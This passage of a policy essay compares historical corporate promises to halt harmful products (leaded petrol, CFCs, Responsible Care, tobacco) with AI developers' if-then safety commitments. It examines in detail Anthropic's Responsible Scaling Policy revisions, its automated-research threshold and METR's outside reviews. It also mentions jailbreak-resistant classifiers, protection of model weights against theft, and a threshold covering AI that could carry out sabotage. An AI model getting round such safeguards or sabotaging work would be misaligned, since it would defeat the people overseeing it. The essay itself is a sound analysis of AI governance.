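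Philip Morris then tried to shape the standards of epidemiology to prevent further restrictions on smoking. The agency treats such efforts as part of a wider pattern among corporate interest groups, and UCSF (2001) describes one of them in detail. Between 1994 and 2000, the company was behind apparently independent seminars on "Good Epidemiology Practices" in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. Second-hand smoke raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly a quarter, so a standard that ignored any increase smaller than a doubling would keep this danger out of official reports.

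Tobacco companies kept using this tactic after the argument about whether smoking kills was over. When the British government consulted on standardised cigarette packaging, two tobacco companies judged the supporting studies by "unrealistic and perfectionist criteria", according to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*. They also left out the industry's own highly relevant research on packaging.

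There is little sign so far that AI developers have raised their standards of evidence in the same way. Several of them took precautions in 2025 that required much less than proof of harm, and the academics who called for evidence in 2024 became more flexible that year. But this record covers only a few years, and the tobacco companies raised their standards over decades.

Judging models by marginal risk could allow a similar, unannounced shift. If a model counts as dangerous only when it adds to the risk from existing tools, and those tools include last year's models, each new model may add only a little. The total danger could then grow considerably without any single release crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline, such as what a novice could do with a 2023 search engine, would prevent this.

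#### A point at which to act

Tobacco executives sometimes promised to stop selling cigarettes if they proved harmful, but didn't specify what evidence would count as proof. Many people who take the evidence-first position on AI don't specify this either.

If-then commitments are supposed to fill this gap, which makes them nearly the opposite of a doubt campaign in this respect. A company that has named a dangerous capability in advance will find it awkward to claim later that nobody knows whether the capability matters, although it can still rewrite the threshold. The 1989 tobacco planning document is therefore a better precedent for the charge against safety frameworks than the 1969 memo about doubt. A critic who wants to use that precedent would need a similar document from an AI developer.

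### When companies give the warning themselves

Hiscott acknowledges that some AI leaders openly discuss the risks of their technology, and suggests a cynical explanation. They may be emphasising or even exaggerating the danger to present themselves as the only people who can deal with it. Regulators who believed them would rely on the companies for guidance, which would give the companies more control over their own oversight.

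AI companies may be exaggerating their warnings to delay regulation, but this explanation makes the comparison with tobacco very hard to test. If silence about risk is a sign of concealment and warnings are a sign of manipulation, nothing a company says about risk can count in its favour. Exaggerated warnings would also be a risky way to delay a law. Cigarette makers reassured people, which gave legislators less reason to act. A company that tells legislators its product might kill everyone gives them more reason to act, unless it also persuades them that it has the danger under control. A safety framework could provide that reassurance.

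The argument is stronger in a more modest form, which is that a company can sincerely warn about a future danger and still oppose the rules a government proposes today. It may think the dangerous models are some years away, or that the particular rule is badly designed. It may also support regulation in principle but object to its cost. None of this requires lying about the science, so we can't tell from a company's warnings whether it is helping to postpone binding law.

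The oil company ExxonMobil, for example, announced its support for a carbon tax in 2009. In 2021 Greenpeace released a secretly filmed interview in which an ExxonMobil lobbyist said that a carbon tax would not happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. Darren Woods, the chief executive, condemned the remarks and said they did not represent the company's position. One lobbyist's comments don't prove what the board intended, but they show how a company can accept both the danger of climate change and the need for a law while expecting to pay nothing.

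Pointing out that AI developers warn about catastrophe is therefore a good answer to the accusation that they are manufacturing doubt, but not to the charge that they are postponing regulation.

### What California took from these cases

The 2025 California report on frontier AI policy argued for openness, citing the tobacco and oil cases as warnings about what happens when companies hold most of the relevant knowledge and outsiders can't check what they say. It recommended public disclosure, independent testing and protection for whistleblowers, and took no position on any particular bill. Its three leaders, Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, also signed that year's statement on evidence-based AI policy, so they were not opposed to asking for evidence.

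This is a sensible use of the cases because it doesn't depend on AI developers having bad motives. If cigarette makers had been required to publish their internal research reviews, members of Congress could have read Teague's conclusions alongside the Frank Statement. But disclosure might not have produced a strong law. The Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and Congress still chose a mild warning on the pack and stopped the states from requiring a stronger one.

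## Chemical makers' promises to stop if harm was shown

Tobacco and oil companies mostly avoided saying what evidence would make them act, but the makers of two chemical products did say. In 1925 the companies behind leaded petrol said they would withdraw it if it endangered the public, and fifty years later DuPont made a similar promise about the gases it sold for aerosol cans and refrigerators. These promises are the closest historical precedents for if-then commitments, because each had a condition and a consequence. Both products proved harmful, and governments eventually banned them.

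### The leaded petrol conference

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, which let engineers build more efficient engines. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, sold the additive. Several workers died at plants that made or mixed the concentrated additive. After newspapers covered the deaths, US Surgeon General Hugh Cumming invited companies, scientists, health officials and unions to a one-day conference in Washington on 20 May 1925.

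The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) records Cumming saying that no federal law let his agency restrict a product like leaded petrol, though states and cities could. He was nevertheless "quite certain, from assurances given both to me and to the public", that nobody would need to use police powers if leaded petrol proved harmful. This is a rare record of an official giving a company's promise as a reason not to expect a law. It is weaker evidence that the promise prevented one, since Cumming had no authority to issue a rule himself.

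Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who had tested the additive on animals, made the promise most clearly. If anyone showed an actual danger to the public, he said, "the distribution of gasoline with lead in it will be discontinued from that moment." But he also said that nobody should discard such an important material on the basis of opinions rather than facts. This left critics to prove harm, an approach later called the Kehoe rule.

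Ethyl's representatives gave different conditions for withdrawing the additive. Frank Howard called it an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof should stop it. E. W. Webb said the company had told Cumming it would stop selling if there was "any indication of a public hazard". An indication is much easier to find than proof, and the scientists in the room may already have supplied one. Yandell Henderson of Yale calculated that a person on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours, and cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

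Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of it over the country each year. He didn't know whether that would poison anyone, but he wanted proof that it wouldn't before sales resumed. Kehoe also thought the evidence was incomplete, but he and Aub disagreed about what should happen in the meantime.

Ethyl had suspended sales on 5 May. Webb said that the board had done so "without any pressure whatsoever", but the Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee (1959) later wrote that the Surgeon General had suggested the suspension. New York State's health commissioner wanted the conference to call for the suspension to continue while a committee investigated. Howard objected "most strenuously", and Webb complained that such a call would force the company to do what it would do voluntarily. The delegates instead endorsed the company's own decision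 as wise. Cumming reminded them that he couldn't have compelled anything.

A Pennsylvania official raised a better objection, asking how anyone could study the product's effects on people if nobody was using it. Haven Emerson of Columbia University answered that researchers could get supplies for clinical tests without the company resuming general sales. AI developers can likewise give outside testers access to a model before releasing it.

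### Seventy years of lead

*Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled how people handled it. The committee warned that longer experience or wider use might reveal dangers it had not seen, and wanted the government to keep studying the fuel. The Public Health Service drew up *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*, which it left to individual states to adopt, and sales resumed in 1926.

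Independent experts had therefore judged once whether the condition was met, when the product was new and few people had breathed its exhaust for long. Nobody had agreed when they would do so again. The government did not carry out the long-term studies, and for about four decades much of the American research on lead came from Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which the industry funded. Even before the conference, critics had complained that manufacturers could influence the government's own tests at the Bureau of Mines, as The World, a New York newspaper, reported in May 1925.

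Kehoe's near-monopoly mattered because his comparisons were flawed. He told the conference that people who worked with the additive had no more lead in their excreta than people with no industrial exposure, so the amounts were not particularly important. Aub disputed this. He had analysed bones from 26 people after amputations and found lead in only seven, most of whom had been around lead before. Kehoe went on to argue that some lead in the human body was normal, and that people could safely excrete the lead they absorbed if it stayed below a certain level.

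In 1965, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, estimated that typical Americans carried roughly 100 times the natural amount of lead. He had learned to measure tiny amounts of lead while working out the age of the Earth. His estimate meant that Kehoe's "unexposed" people were a flawed comparison group, because they had been exposed too. Leaded petrol had been on sale for more than 40 years by the time anyone with independent funding and better instruments checked.

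The companies never withdrew leaded petrol under their 1925 promise. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limits on lead in petrol in the 1970s. Ethyl challenged them in court and lost in 1976, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of actual harm. Car makers had their own reason to want unleaded fuel, because they had begun fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

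They might have done so at some cost. Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, told the 1925 conference that his researchers could also prevent knocking with alcohols and certain other fuels, but that ordinary petrol, which made up most of the supply, did not work. Tetraethyl lead was cheap and worked in tiny quantities, so the alternatives were unattractive as long as nobody counted the harm from lead.

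### DuPont's pledge on CFCs

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, suggested that CFCs could drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

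*Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper hostile to the company, quotes an advertisement in the *New York Times* of 30 June 1975. In it, DuPont said that if "reputable evidence" showed that some of these gases caused a health hazard through ozone loss, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The paper also quotes a trade magazine in which DuPont's chairman, about two weeks later, dismissed the ozone theory as "a science fiction tale". If the quotation is accurate, the chairman, who would presumably have had to approve a shutdown, had little doubt that the research would find no such hazard.

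DuPont also used the pledge to oppose legislation. On 30 April 1975 a Nevada committee considered a bill to ban aerosol containers. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record a Dr Coffman of DuPont asking legislators to wait two or three years for research, which he expected to be complete by the end of 1977. He said DuPont had publicly committed to withdrawing the products if the studies showed that they damaged ozone. But the ban would not have taken effect until 1 January 1980, two years after he expected the research to be complete, so legislators could have passed it immediately and repealed it if the studies found no danger.

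His request had some basis. An analysis in Resources noted that nobody had yet observed a change in global ozone and that the atmosphere might contain unknown reactions. In a talk from the mid-1970s that Perfumer & Flavorist (2016) put online, a DuPont researcher said that delaying action until 1978 would add at most an undetectable 0.5 percent to ozone depletion. This was a proper argument for waiting, with a date and an estimate of the harm, but it became much weaker after 1978.

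The pledge did not prevent the first rules. Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols, and federal agencies later phased out nonessential aerosol uses. Customers moved even faster. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its products, other large companies followed, and as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was at risk.

### The years when little happened

The hardest test of the pledge came around 1980, when the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer. The EPA proposed extending its rules to other uses and eventually banning the chemicals. DuPont kept producing CFCs and helped set up a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal.

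Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 then lowered the estimate of likely depletion to 2 to 4 percent, and the new Reagan administration was unsympathetic to further regulation. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, which its scientists had identified by the late 1970s but considered too toxic or too costly. Maxwell and Briscoe think public interest had faded so much by then that the industry no longer needed its lobbying group. The pledge may have reassured some officials, but the lower estimates and the change of president are simpler explanations for the lull.

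In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, agreeing to cooperate on research and protect the ozone layer, but set no limits on CFCs. That spring British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which nobody's models had predicted. CFC production was also growing again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began reviewing the evidence and found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested.

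That September DuPont announced its support for an international agreement to limit CFCs. It still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, and said that scientists might need decades to resolve the main uncertainties. It concluded that governments should limit emissions in the meantime, because scientists couldn't specify a safe rate of growth. DuPont had spent a decade citing much the same uncertainty as a reason to wait, and it didn't say that the 1975 condition had been met.

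In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production. On 4 March 1988 Richard Heckert, by then DuPont's chairman, wrote to US senators that the company stood by its 1975 commitment, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." Eleven days later an international panel reported that ozone over parts of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

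### Why DuPont stopped

DuPont executives said they had made the decision because of the science. One told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects during the week of the decision. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, pointed out that the company acted voluntarily and more than two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out. The timing supports the executives' account, at least of why the announcement came in March 1988 and not a year later.

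Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to what had changed by 1986. The two main CFCs had become cheap commodities with poor profits, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies could make them. Customers wouldn't pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. Steed also believed by 1986 that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry took decisive action. An international agreement would also bind DuPont's European competitors, and would probably allow a slower transition than American law. DuPont wanted 20 or 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten.

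These explanations are compatible. Bad news about ozone made regulation more likely, and regulation made the substitutes profitable. A rival at the British company ICI said the 1988 announcement was hardly a major shift, because everyone already knew that CFCs were on their way out. We can't tell from this case whether DuPont would have kept its promise if the substitutes had been worthless, because it never faced that choice.

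Even after 1988, DuPont argued about how quickly production should end. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. The following year DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up its timetable, and President George H. W. Bush then set the end of 1995 as the American deadline. Users had found replacements faster than DuPont expected. Electronics manufacturers, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards.

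### Responsible Care and the value of outside checks

In March 1954 George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, also told tobacco distributors that the company would stop business the next day if it had any thought or knowledge that its product harmed consumers. Taken literally, this was a lower threshold than Ethyl's or DuPont's, because suspicion alone would have been enough. But only the company could say what it thought or knew, and it kept selling cigarettes.

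The cases above each involve a single company or product, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme allows a comparison between companies that made a promise and companies that didn't. The US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the programme in 1989, after disasters such as the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, had badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes, including one on preventing pollution, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes didn't specify how much pollution to cut. Each member set its own targets and reported on its own progress, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

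In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the government's register of toxic releases. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

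Companies were more likely to belong to the programme if they were larger, were better known, or polluted more than their peers. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution about saying that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it didn't make them improve faster.

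The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years. A member of Responsible Care could truthfully have advertised a large reduction and credited the programme, even though companies outside it were doing at least as well.

Later researchers tried harder to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and also found no sign that membership reduced pollution. Several estimates in an earlier draft showed members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rising by 7 to 9 percent relative to comparable plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe an academic dispute over voluntary programmes in general, with some researchers finding that they work quite well.

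The programme's record on accidents looks better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, found that the programme made serious accidents less likely. A company has more reason to keep a promise about accidents than one about routine emissions, because an explosion destroys its own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people.

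Responsible Care began requiring independent certification in 2005, 16 years after it started, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King and Lenox had suggested outside checks and contrasted Responsible Care with a nuclear power industry programme that inspected its members and could report them to the federal regulator. The regulator once ordered a shutdown. The nuclear programme was formally voluntary, but members knew that the regulator could act on the programme's findings.

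### The cases side by side

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the evidence | Mostly industry-funded researchers until the 1960s | Universities, governments and DuPont | The government's public register, for emissions |
| Who judged the trigger | A government committee in 1926, then the companies | DuPont | Each member, with no fixed trigger |
| Threshold stated in advance | "Actual" danger, with no figure | "Significant" threat, with no figure | None, since members chose their own targets |
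| Substitute | Other fuels, but less convenient | Known by the late 1970s, but costly | Depended on the plant and chemical |
| Time before companies acted | Never under the promise; US road ban after 71 years | 13 years to the announcement, about 20 to the end of US production | Members cut pollution, but no faster than others |

The largest difference between lead and CFCs is who held the evidence. Any well-equipped laboratory could study the ozone layer, and DuPont could not stop the British team in Antarctica or suppress its findings. Other scientists could in principle have studied lead in people, but few had the money, and those who did mostly got it from the industry. This difference probably helps explain why governments acted much sooner on CFCs, though the availability of substitutes and the frightening image of a hole in the sky also helped.

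None of the companies named a finding that would oblige them to act. Suppose DuPont had promised in 1975 to phase out CFCs if the National Academy predicted an ozone loss of more than 10 percent. The Academy's 16 percent forecast would have triggered the promise around 1980. Three years later, with the forecast down to between 2 and 4 percent, DuPont would have seemed to have given up a good business for no reason, though by 1988 the decision would have looked wise. A threshold set in advance can trigger action too early, and people who want companies to keep such promises have to accept some false alarms.

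### How far this applies to AI

AI safety frameworks have one important advantage over the chemical makers' promises, because a capability threshold is supposed to take effect before anyone gets hurt. This advantage depends on the threshold staying the same, and developers have revised theirs.

Evidence about AI models resembles both chemical cases. Outside researchers can test a model once its developer releases it, much as they could measure ozone. Before release, when an if-then commitment is supposed to apply, they see only what the developer lets them see. Giving outside testers access before release therefore matters more than defining "significant" more carefully. A single early review, like the 1926 committee's, is not enough.

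DuPont's experience with substitutes suggests that some AI commitments will be much easier to keep than others. Better security or stronger filters let a developer keep selling its model, just as the new refrigerants let DuPont stay in business. During a long pause, the developer would have only its older models to sell, and rivals may soon overtake those. A developer's record of adding safeguards is therefore weak evidence that it would pause.

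DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended partly on assurances that European producers wouldn't gain from it. An AI developer with an escape clause in its commitment has a similar worry that rivals will gain if it stops. A treaty or law that binds those rivals could make the promise much easier to keep, so a company that seriously intends to stop at a threshold should want one.

Ethyl and DuPont both cited their conditional promises when they resisted outside action, which also gives some support to the charge that companies use such promises to hold off regulation. The cases are better evidence of how companies used the promises than of whether the promises worked.

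These cases are famous because the promises failed, so they can't show how often such promises fail. Suppose companies made 100 conditional promises about products, and ten of the products proved harmful. If six of the ten companies stopped promptly, historians would have little to write about them. The other four would become case studies, and a reader might conclude that such promises always fail, even though companies had kept most of the ones that mattered. Nobody has compiled a full list of these promises, so we don't know how often companies keep them.

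The lead and CFC cases aren't fully independent. General Motors' researchers developed both products in the 1920s, and DuPont had a stake in both, so the cases may be evidence about a few American companies as much as about conditional promises in general. Responsible Care provides far more data, but its members promised to manage pollution better and never promised to stop selling anything.

AI could also cause harm faster than lead and CFCs, which built up over decades. The slow buildup gave companies time to stall and governments time to recover from the delay. The ozone layer is healing because the damage came slowly enough for a treaty to stop it. A model that helped someone start an epidemic might cause most of its harm within months, so even a delay far shorter than DuPont's 13 years could be too long. But some tests of AI models take days, so a developer doesn't have to wait for damage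 to appear to find out whether it has reached a threshold.

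## Who defines and revises the thresholds

DuPont decided for itself whether the evidence against CFCs met the condition it had set, and critics say AI developers now decide for themselves whether their models have reached dangerous capability thresholds. Testing this claim means asking who writes the threshold, who tests the model, who interprets the result, who can rewrite the policy and who outside the company can check any of it. Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it logs every revision of its policy and has let outsiders review some of its judgements.

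### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. The first covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that can replace the few specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, especially AI research.

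Anthropic's own experts assess the models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect board members. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the danger anyway (marginal risk).

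The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No regulator or outside expert has to agree. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or Trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations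 anonymously.

On paper, then, Anthropic controls almost every step of defining and revising its thresholds, as critics claim. Whether this does any harm depends on how the company has used that control.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had concluded that it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model guiding a novice through making a weapon was low, although it had not found that the model could do this.

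The safeguards included classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations for weapons-related content) and limits on how fast data could leave the company's servers, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) without something very much like its policy. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public promise gave them a common goal. This is probably the best example so far of an if-then commitment working, because the company accepted a real burden on weak evidence without a regulator requiring it.

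Anthropic had also just changed what the safeguards had to achieve. Version 2.2, published eight days earlier, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security had to stop. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is sensible, but the timing illustrates how a developer can adjust the required safeguards (the "then") as well as the threshold that triggers them (the "if"). Karnofsky says that staff disagreed about what level 3 security meant, and that some thought it should stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights.

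The activation also exposed a problem with the original plan. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone", where a company can't show that its model is safe but can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. If, for example, a developer adds safeguards once it sees a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, but legislators wait until they are 70 percent sure, every estimate between those figures lies in the grey zone. Better tests might take years to move a model out of it.

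In 2023, METR and Karnofsky imagined that a careful company would reach a clear line and then warn the authorities. Karnofsky now thinks that a company that paused when it was unclear whether it had crossed the line would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. One commenter on his post replied that developers share responsibility for how much proof politicians want, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should be telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Amodei did call on the industry to slow down in September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause.

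### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

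*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, compares the new policy with the old one. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the promise, and kept only a higher threshold for much faster progress. It also turned protection against theft by the most capable states, which the old policy would have required at higher thresholds, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

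In return, Anthropic promised Risk Reports, which cover models it uses internally as well as those it sells, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and judges whether it has met them. In *Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company records meeting one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

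#### From escape clause to competitor clause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely. The second version, in 2024, was much more permissive and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation.

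Anthropic never used either clause and instead rewrote the policy in 2026. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start from a high standard that it could lower if its rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's new promises depend on evidence about its competitors that will be hard to get. It will delay a model that passes the research threshold if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build one, or if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can contain the danger and Anthropic can't yet do the same. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, neither promise applies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision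 entirely to the company.

### Karnofsky's reasons and the replies

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He says he knew of no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. Some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thought the old policy discouraged honest assessment, because he had felt pressure to declare models below the thresholds.

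He considered keeping the promise until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and because other companies would learn from a last-minute retreat that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

Habryka replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure. The commenter also said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he thinks people should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change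 dramatically, and says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

His point about honest assessment is the strongest of these arguments, but it is equally a reason to let someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic mainly reduced the burden of concluding that a model has crossed it, and gave outsiders a limited right to comment.

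Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and then warmed to it. They think the company was unlikely to pause under the old version anyway, and that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise it would break. They value the Risk Reports, especially for internal models, but think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers may weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports. They also say Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only collective action will work, and could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals. Their favourable verdict assumes that the pause promise was worth little, as Campos and other critics had said of such promises in 2023.

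### A threshold with five wordings

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research repeatedly since it added one in 2024.

| Date | Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two levels: doing an entry-level researcher's job, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
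| April 2026 | 3.1 | A similar acceleration, with revised criteria |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress in a way likely to lead to further acceleration |

The current version of Anthropic's policy compares the pace of progress with the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so overall capability grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which makes the growth 81-fold (9 × 9). The use of AI in research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase in pace.

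Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress is demanding. If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 27, which is normally three years' progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, effective labour has to grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. A threshold set at doubling researchers' productivity would therefore be reached far earlier, so Anthropic's choice of which quantity to double largely determined when its threshold would apply.

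The July revision also narrowed the threshold. Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI only maintained a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed sharply. The company said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't indicate, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

#### The first close call

Anthropic wrote in its public report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speedup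 of 1.97.

In the policy's example, a pace of 1.97 would improve capability about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that gap to mean much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who did not work on the review or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November.

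METR's involvement was a check because readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also made a difference. It found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public text.

Anthropic set the terms on which METR could examine its evidence. The company could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers, which may well be true. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. But readers can't check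 that material themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgment of it, as they previously relied on Anthropic's.

On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended prospectus for the company's stock market listing, but found no separate announcement on its website. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets the company act on an expected doubling. Anthropic didn't specify in the prospectus which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to become.

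The 2025 policy would probably have required a pause or a severe slowdown if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed this threshold. The current policy requires it to pursue a list of security and monitoring projects and publish reports on them, with outside review. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be candid once doing so had milder consequences, and the November statement is consistent with that prediction. The company also reached the threshold without having to stop, as critics had feared. Investor-protection law may have encouraged this candour too, because a company can face legal claims for misleading statements in a prospectus.

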